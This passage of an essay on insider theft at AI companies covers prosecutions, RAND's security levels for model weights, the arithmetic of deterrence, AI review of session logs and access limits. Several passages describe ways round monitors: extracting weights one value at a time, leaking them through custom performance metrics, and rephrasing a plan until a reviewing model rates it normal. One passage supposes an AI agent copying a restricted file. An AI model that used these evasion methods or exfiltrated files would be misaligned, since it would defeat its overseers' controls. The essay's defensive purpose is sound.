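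On this account, logs of the first uploads existed for 19 months before anyone searched them in a way that revealed the uploads. Evidence from outside the system prompted that search, as can happen when a stolen customer list turns up at a competitor. The uploads began long before his last month at Google, so a check limited to that month would have missed them.

Getting caught once didn't stop Ding either. He signed a statement telling Google that he had deleted everything, which the indictment dates to 8 December. It dates his resignation to 26 December. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If all three dates are right, he made that download days after signing the statement.

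His case also shows how easy it is to misclassify an insider. The judge threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven remaining counts, for trade-secret theft, suggest an employee who took work with him to start a company more than a recruited spy.

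Each trade-secret count carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, so Ding could in theory have received 70 years for the seven counts. In September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. According to the indictment, a Chinese start-up offered him a salary of about $14,800 a month in 2022, so the restitution is roughly a year's salary there.

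Federal judges rarely stack maximum sentences, so 70 years was never a realistic prediction, but even the 10-year maximum for a single count was ten times Ding's sentence. Reading about his case would correct an engineer who knew only the statute and so greatly overestimated the formal penalty. Each increase in severity adds less deterrence than the one before, so this correction may weaken deterrence less than the tenfold gap suggests. Ding also lost his job, and MLex reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network. He is appealing, so the sentence may change.

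### The Ghandali allegations

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. This account comes only from the prosecution, and the three are presumed innocent. If convicted, each faces up to 10 years in prison for each trade-secret count and up to 20 for obstruction.

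According to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Samaneh Ghandali moved hundreds of files out of Google. The company's security systems detected this in August 2023, and Google revoked her access. She then signed a statement that she had shared nothing outside the company. Prosecutors allege that she and Khosravi went on using secrets already stored on their own devices, and that over the following months they photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential information from Google and from Khosravi's employer.

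If the allegations are true, the couple was detected but not deterred. They also allegedly searched for how long a phone company keeps messages "to print out for court", which would mean they took the risk of prosecution seriously. They responded by concealing what they had done and changing their method, a form of displacement.

Becker's model can explain such a response. A person who has already copied hundreds of files faces most of the penalty whether or not she stops, so stopping gains her little, while hiding the evidence might save her from all of it. The threat of punishment deters most before the first theft. After that, recovering devices and cutting off access help an employer more than further warnings, and Google could do neither at another company where her husband still worked.

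### The Alfozan allegations

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, put it there. According to the criminal complaint, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), office cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

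A hidden camera later filmed him allegedly checking the device, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have made other allegations in court filings but have not charged him over them. They say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when he was due to start parental leave. He also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a filing that AsiaOne describes. *OpenAI employee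 who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) also reports an allegation that he uploaded and photographed confidential files.

The defence disputes the spying allegation. A defence motion said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. On 24 November, the judge who had ordered him held in October released him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors asked the court to reverse the release, with a hearing due on 3 December.

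Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes a filing in which prosecutors leave the motive open, suggesting that he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. If he did what he is accused of, he could belong with the departing employees or with the recruited ones.

His alleged situation also makes it unclear how easily he could have been deterred. Flying home would have left him with less to lose. But prosecutors say he told the Saudi royal that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested, so being fired before then would have been expensive. If he did plant the recorder, he either forgot about the office cameras or assumed that nobody would check the footage, which would have been reasonable as long as the recorder stayed hidden.

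### What known cases leave out

These cases show only that monitoring sometimes fails to deter misconduct. They don't establish that determined insiders ignore monitoring, because they leave out everyone whom monitoring deterred and everyone who committed misconduct without being caught.

Suppose 100 people in an industry are tempted to steal in a given year, and three cases become public. Both of these invented histories fit:

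| | Deterred | Went ahead | Share caught and made public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring deters nearly everyone | 96 | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Monitoring deters few people | 10 | 90 | 3.3% | 3 |

Someone who knew only the three cases couldn't tell these histories apart.

Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample of the failures. Security Magazine's *Inside the mind of an insider threat* warns that figures on insider events are always suspect because so many go unreported. Before a theft is prosecuted, the employer has to discover it, decide that reporting it is worth the embarrassment, and interest a prosecutor. Several of the cases above came to light partly through events outside routine log review: documents spreading online, a conference presentation, and a recorder found by chance. Thefts that leave no such trace are probably missing from the known cases more often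 than others.

Prosecutors' priorities also shape the sample. Federal prosecutors in northern California brought the Ding, Ghandali, Alfozan and Abouammo cases, and all four involve an alleged link to another country. An employee who takes files to an American competitor may only be sued, as in the X.AI case, or quietly dismissed. The prosecutions are therefore poor evidence that most insiders who steal have foreign ties, and even weaker evidence that most staff with foreign ties are risky.

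The critical path has a similar problem, because Shaw and Sellers worked backwards from people who had committed hostile acts. Stress, arguments and odd behaviour are also common among staff who never steal. Suppose one employee in 10,000 steals in a given year, and 80% of thieves and 5% of honest staff show the warning signs. In a company with 10,000 staff, about 500 honest employees and, on average, 0.8 thieves would show the signs, so only about one in 600 of those showing them would be a thief.

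A manager who sees these signs still has reason to ask how the employee is doing, but little reason to accuse them. Accusing 500 honest people could create the grievances described in the path. To find out which signs matter, and whether monitoring stops people who show them, researchers would need to follow similar employees who had the same stressors and access but did nothing wrong. Employers hold those records but have little reason to compile a file on someone who never caused trouble.

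## Monitoring staff who have access to model weights

Few people at an AI company need to open the weights of its best model. Customers and most staff send the model text and read its replies without touching the files. Engineers who train the model or set it up in a new data centre need closer access, as do some researchers. RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside them) gives users the full weights.

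A session recording would clearly show someone copying the weights with an ordinary command, but a skilled engineer could take them in less obvious ways. RAND warns that code that returns one weight at a time can extract a whole model if someone runs it often enough. A program that reports how well the model performed can also leak the weights if users can define the performance measure themselves. A reviewer watching the recording might mistake either method for a repetitive experiment.

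### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, mostly security specialists and senior staff at AI companies, and used their advice to define five levels of protection for weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Measures that bear on staff monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights and when |
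| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | A record of every sensitive action that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff know about the monitoring, people review a sample of activity, and the company runs an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A built-in delay for review, logs protected by hardware, and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
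| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, and weights on a completely isolated network |

A company at level 2 already records a great deal, but RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats this level covers and calls them one of the biggest remaining risks. Protection against insiders starts at level 3, where the company tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights "to create deterrence among nonaligned employees". RAND cites no study for this deterrent effect, so the claim is best read as the judgement of experienced people.

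The insider programme at level 3 includes background checks on all staff and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights. Employees learn how to report suspicious behaviour. The company may also tell them that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, and ask them to sign a statement about it. Research on crime suggests that this threat will add less deterrence than a higher chance of getting caught would.

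RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve security level 5. Its experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about each higher level, so there is less consensus on the measures that matter most against insiders.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. Insider programmes again start at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, a company would vet staff to government standards and restrict researchers' travel and communication. These measures would probably disrupt work more than those at the same levels for weights, because the company would have to control conversations and documents as well as a few servers.

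### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from US intelligence and law enforcement, according to a Financial Times investigation published in November and summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own employees. The company told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly and monitors them for insider risk. At Meta, the team building the most advanced models works in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

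Experienced investigators may make monitoring more credible to staff. But the hires don't show how much recorded activity anyone reads.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository. OpenAI replied that this repository doesn't contain the weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. In August 2026, according to one source, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving its security systems.

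*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. It notes that some of Anthropic's controls come closer to level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. A company with a single overall level may still protect some assets much better than others. If the accounts of OpenAI are right, it guarded its weights much more closely than the related code and research notes.

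Of these companies, Anthropic has published the most ambitious plan for reviewing what staff do. As of May 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* included a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027. The company would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to analyse them for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems.

### The argument for recording as a deterrent

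A company that records sessions in order to deter theft of its weights is relying on five claims:

1. Staff who can reach the weights know about the recording.
2. Knowing about it makes them think that a thief would be more likely to get caught.
3. This belief stops some people who would otherwise steal.
4. Those people don't take the weights, or something equally valuable, by another route.
5. The harm to trust and research is smaller than the benefit.

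The fractions for the first four claims multiply. Suppose that 95% of the people who would steal without recording know about the recording, 60% of those see a higher risk, 30% of those decide against the theft, and 70% of those don't find another route. Recording would then deter about 12% of thefts. These numbers are guesses, but they show how claims that are each fairly plausible can together imply a modest effect.

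The evidence for the claims comes mainly from studies of waiters, fundraisers, hospital staff, police officers and ordinary offenders. How well it applies to AI engineers depends on the claim.

### Knowing about the recording and believing in it

An employer can easily tell staff that they are monitored, and a short survey would show whether they remember it. Anthropic gives all full-time employees the unredacted version of its roadmap, so they can read about the planned review. It removes some details from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, but a full-time employee planning a theft would still have access to those details.

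Contractors are easier to overlook than employees, and a company that explains its monitoring only to its own employees will not deter everyone with access. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. There is no suggestion that anyone took the weights.

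Knowing about monitoring does not reliably make staff think they will be caught. Body cameras had no detectable effect on the behaviour of police officers in Washington, DC, who knew they were wearing them. AI staff may be even harder to deter, because some of them built the monitoring systems and know what those systems miss. Others have spent years telling managers that the company's controls are lax. A login banner announcing the monitoring probably won't convince either group that they are likely to be caught.

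Visible enforcement might deter insider misconduct. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Colleagues who hear of such a case learn that the company investigates and acts. But they may not learn much about their chance of being caught copying weights, because studies of young offenders differ on how much an arrest for one crime makes other crimes seem risky.

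### One theft, a large gain and no second chance

The evidence on workplace monitoring is least useful for judging whether a higher perceived risk of being caught would deter someone from stealing model weights. The best field studies measured small, repeated misconduct, whereas someone stealing weights may act only once, for a gain worth more than years of salary.

Some AI staff have an unusual amount to lose. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI reportedly let current and former employees sell up to $30 million of shares each in October 2025, and about 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each.

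Suppose a buyer offers an engineer $5 million for a copy of a model, and she values the legal trouble and lost career at $4 million. She would come out $1 million ahead even if she were certain to be caught. If she also had $6 million of shares that she would forfeit on dismissal, her loss would be $10 million, and a 50% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter her. Once she has sold the shares and moved the money somewhere safe, the deterrent is much weaker again. This gives employers a reason to pay staff partly in shares that take years to vest.

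Monitoring doesn't deter someone who joins in order to steal. In its stock-market filing, which Constantin quotes, Anthropic says it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. Someone hired under an invented name has little to fear from dismissal or disgrace. Anthropic also warns that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Checking identities and offering staff a safe way to ask for help should do more against these threats than recording what staff do.

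Monitoring software cut flagged theft in American restaurants by 22%, and a restaurant benefits from that reduction every week. An AI company can't undo the theft of its weights, so it needs to prevent even the first one. If a company would otherwise lose its weights once every ten years on average, a 22% cut in that rate from recording would raise the average wait for the first theft to just under 13 years. The chance of at least one theft within five years would fall from 39% to 32%. This is a real improvement, but the company would still be unwise to rely on it.

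### Other routes to the same prize

Model weights are harder to move through an unmonitored channel than most secrets because they are so large. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more. Nobody can memorise that much data, and photographing a screen, the method prosecutors describe in the Ghandali case, wouldn't work either. A photograph of a screen full of text captures perhaps five kilobytes, so copying one terabyte would take about 200 million pictures.

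That advantage disappears if copies of the weights are on servers that the company doesn't record, because misconduct could shift to those servers. RAND accepts at level 2 that researchers may have made untracked copies, and it doesn't require a company to keep the weights in a small number of central locations until level 3.

A thief can also switch from stealing weights to stealing algorithmic improvements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who stole two years of such improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power. Unlike the weights, the key ideas might fit into a few pages or a conversation.

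They mention that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. This could be a sensible use of a limited budget, but it would also push a determined thief towards the insights. A stolen training method would be a poor substitute for a buyer such as a criminal group that wants a working model and can't afford to train one, but a state or a large competitor might prefer the method to the weights.

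So the claim about displacement holds up fairly well for the weights, as long as the company controls every copy. It is much weaker for the company's secrets as a whole.

### What monitoring costs in trust and research

The likelier harm from recording a few sensitive servers is that staff become reluctant to share problems or criticise the company. Research on backlash gives little reason to expect that it will lead honest engineers to steal. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers raised questions about AI oversight and independent testing, according to Abdullahi. If researchers conclude that a company treats disclosing safety concerns like stealing trade secrets, monitoring could silence people the public would want to hear from. A company can reduce this risk by stating which disclosures it will never investigate as misconduct, and by keeping the people who review session recordings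 away from complaints.

Security can also slow research. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a close race "can't sacrifice velocity for security", AsiaOne reports.

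The month's delay covers Anthropic's safeguards as a whole, so it isn't a fair estimate of the burden of session recording. A recorder running in the background barely slows anyone. Its main drawbacks are the time reviewers spend and any trust the company loses.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies survey staff widely about how tighter security would affect their work, and design controls with the answers in mind. This seems worthwhile even for a company that has already decided to record staff activity, because staff will know which rules force them into workarounds.

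The possible loss from stolen model weights is so large that even weak deterrence could be worth paying for. If a theft would cost $5 billion and happens once every ten years on average, the expected loss is $500 million a year. Deterring 12% of thefts would save $60 million a year, which would pay for many reviewers. But the same calculation would justify almost any security measure, so it can't show that recording is the best use of the money.

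### Why a clean record proves little

A company might hope to settle the matter by counting thefts. Imagine one with 300 staff who can reach the weights, and no known theft in the two years since it started recording. That is 600 person-years. If each person steals at a rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing no thefts is *e*^(−600*r*). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

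$$e^{-600r} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{600} \approx \frac{3}{600} = 0.5\%$$

Two years without a theft among 300 staff can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a disastrous rate of theft. The "rule of three" estimates the upper 95% confidence limit by dividing 3 by the number of observations. Here that is 3 divided by 600 person-years, or 0.5% per person per year, which would mean 1.5 thefts a year.

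The calculation also assumes that the company would notice every theft. If it notices only a share of them, the upper limit rises in proportion:

| Share of thefts the company would notice | Upper limit on thefts per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 15 |

A company's clean record is very weak evidence against the possibility that 15 people a year steal its best model. That figure is implausible for other reasons, such as the absence of stolen models for sale.

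Comparing companies would not help much. Suppose one company records sessions and another doesn't, each has 300 staff with access, and recording cuts thefts from one every ten years to one every twenty. Researchers would need about 68 thefts in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and it would take roughly 450 years for that many to occur at the two companies combined. Pooling data from the whole industry would shorten the wait, but there are far too few frontier AI companies to reduce it to a few years.

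### What a company can measure

Minor access violations are common enough to study. Examples include opening a restricted model without a work reason, sharing a login, and copying files to an unapproved server. If the same 300 staff commit 60 of these a year, a company could randomly assign half the staff to closer review and tell them about it. If this halved their violations, the two groups would together commit about 45 a year, and the company would reach the 68 violations it needs for the study in about eighteen months. It would take longer if a few people commit most of the violations.

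As in any test of monitoring, the company must count violations using a method separate from the closer review. It could use an automatic check that covers everyone, or a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. RAND includes honeypots at level 3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

Staff's own estimates of the risk of being caught are cheaper to collect. In an anonymous survey, the company could ask, "If someone here copied a large part of a model without permission, how likely is it that the company would identify them within a week?" It can then compare the answers with the results of tests. For security level 3, RAND recommends giving employee credentials to an outside team and having it try to steal the weights. If monitoring catches the team in 12 of 20 attempts, the estimated chance of detection is 60%, with a 95%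 confidence interval of about 36% to 81%.

The company could use the comparison to decide what to do next. If staff underestimate the risk of being caught, for example thinking it is 10% when it is 60%, announcing the test result could deter people at almost no cost. If they overestimate the risk, the company should improve its monitoring quickly and say nothing about the result.

Varying the review rate would show whether more review changes behaviour. A company could review 2%, 20% or all of the sessions on ordinary research systems, with different rates for different teams, and ask staff about the reviewed sessions so that they notice the reviews. Teams talk to each other, though, which would make differences between them harder to detect. The company should not lower the review rate for access to the weights for an experiment, since one theft would do far more harm than the findings are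 worth.

The results would show whether staff believe the monitoring is real and avoid minor misconduct because of it, but not whether it deters theft of weights. An engineer who stops sharing her login because someone might notice is responding to a small risk of embarrassment, and she may never have considered selling a model. If monitoring doesn't reduce minor misconduct, the company has little reason to expect it to deter serious misconduct.

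### When AI reads the logs

AI could remove the shortage of reviewers that makes most workplace recording weak. If a program reads every session, the chance of catching a thief depends mostly on how often the program detects theft. At the recording and tracing rates in the earlier example (95% and 90%), it would have to detect about 39% of thefts to give a thief a one-in-three chance of being caught, and about 58% to reach the 50% chance that would deter the engineer with $6 million in shares.

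A program could also pause a suspicious transfer within seconds, which would protect the weights even from someone whom no punishment could deter.

False alarms limit how sensitive the program can be. If 300 staff each have two sessions a day for 250 working days, the company records 150,000 sessions a year. A program that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 1,500 false alarms, or six every working day. At 0.1%, it would raise about three a week. Investigators could handle three a week carefully, but with six a day they might start dismissing alarms after a glance, and the real review rate would then fall without anyone intending it. Innocent staff would also be questioned much more often.

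Skilled insiders may find ways to fool the program that reviews their logs. Some police officers changed how they spoke to suit the software that scored their videos, and AI engineers understand such software far better than police officers do. An engineer who can use the same model that reviews her logs could describe different versions of her plan to it until she finds one that it classifies as normal.

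A result from another part of AI security suggests how quickly this could happen. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, published by Anthropic, describes an automated system that searches for ways around the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with outsiders it had invited to do the same for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the rewards programme. Those filters check conversations rather than employees' logs, and an insider would have to test her ideas without drawing attention, but a company should still expect AI to help thieves as well as reviewers.

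An employer can make it harder for staff to rehearse ways of evading the monitoring program by keeping the program's instructions from nearly all of them. It can also send a random sample of sessions to human reviewers, so that a plan that reliably evades the program still carries some risk of being caught.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also make it harder to trace misconduct to a person. If an engineer's agent copies a restricted file, the action may be logged under her account, but she can plausibly say she never asked for it. An honest engineer could also come under suspicion for something her agent did. To keep the threat of punishment credible and fair, the company would have to store both the instructions people give their agents and the agents' actions. Anthropic's plan to look for concerning behaviour by both people and AI systems seems to require such records.

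### Limiting access and requiring approval

Monitoring is least likely to deter spies, coerced employees and people who leave angry. Access limits are better suited to these cases because, unlike deterrence, they don't depend on what a thief believes or wants.

At level 3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a system that restricts how much data comes out. At most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Its experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

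Limiting how much data each person can take out of a secure system can work even when many people have access. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. Copying a tenth would still take one insider over eight years, and going much faster would require accomplices. Some experts considered such limits very useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely hamper legitimate work.

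Requiring a second person's approval forces a thief to recruit a colleague or deceive one. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy of the full weights, and that at least two approve any change to sensitive code. The protection depends on how carefully approvers check requests. If they approve 30% of requests without reading them, a thief with a plausible excuse has at least a 30% chance of success. RAND also warns against ways around the rule, such as a button that forces a change through in an emergency.

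Requiring approval has some deterrent effect of its own, because it creates a witness. A would-be thief has to explain her request to a colleague, who will remember it if a copy of the weights later turns up elsewhere.

These limits burden staff more than recording does because they get in the way of honest work every day. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It had put most of its effort into those tests and had not focused on the accompanying physical security.

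If access limits work, fewer thefts are left to deter. For the company described earlier, with an expected loss of $500 million a year, limits that prevented 80% of thefts would save $400 million a year, compared with $60 million from recording alone. Adding recording to the limits would save only another $12 million, by deterring 12% of the thefts behind the remaining $100 million in expected losses. A company that can afford only one of the two should therefore usually choose the limits, unless they would cost it several hundred million dollars a year in lost research.

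Recording is still useful alongside these limits, because somebody has to maintain them and could switch them off. The limits also make recording much easier to do well. If only 20 people can copy the weights and each has two sessions a day, the company records 40 sessions a day. Two full-time reviewers could check every one if each review took fifteen minutes. Limits make theft easier to recognise too, because there are few innocent explanations for an engineer trying to take out fifty times her monthly allowance.
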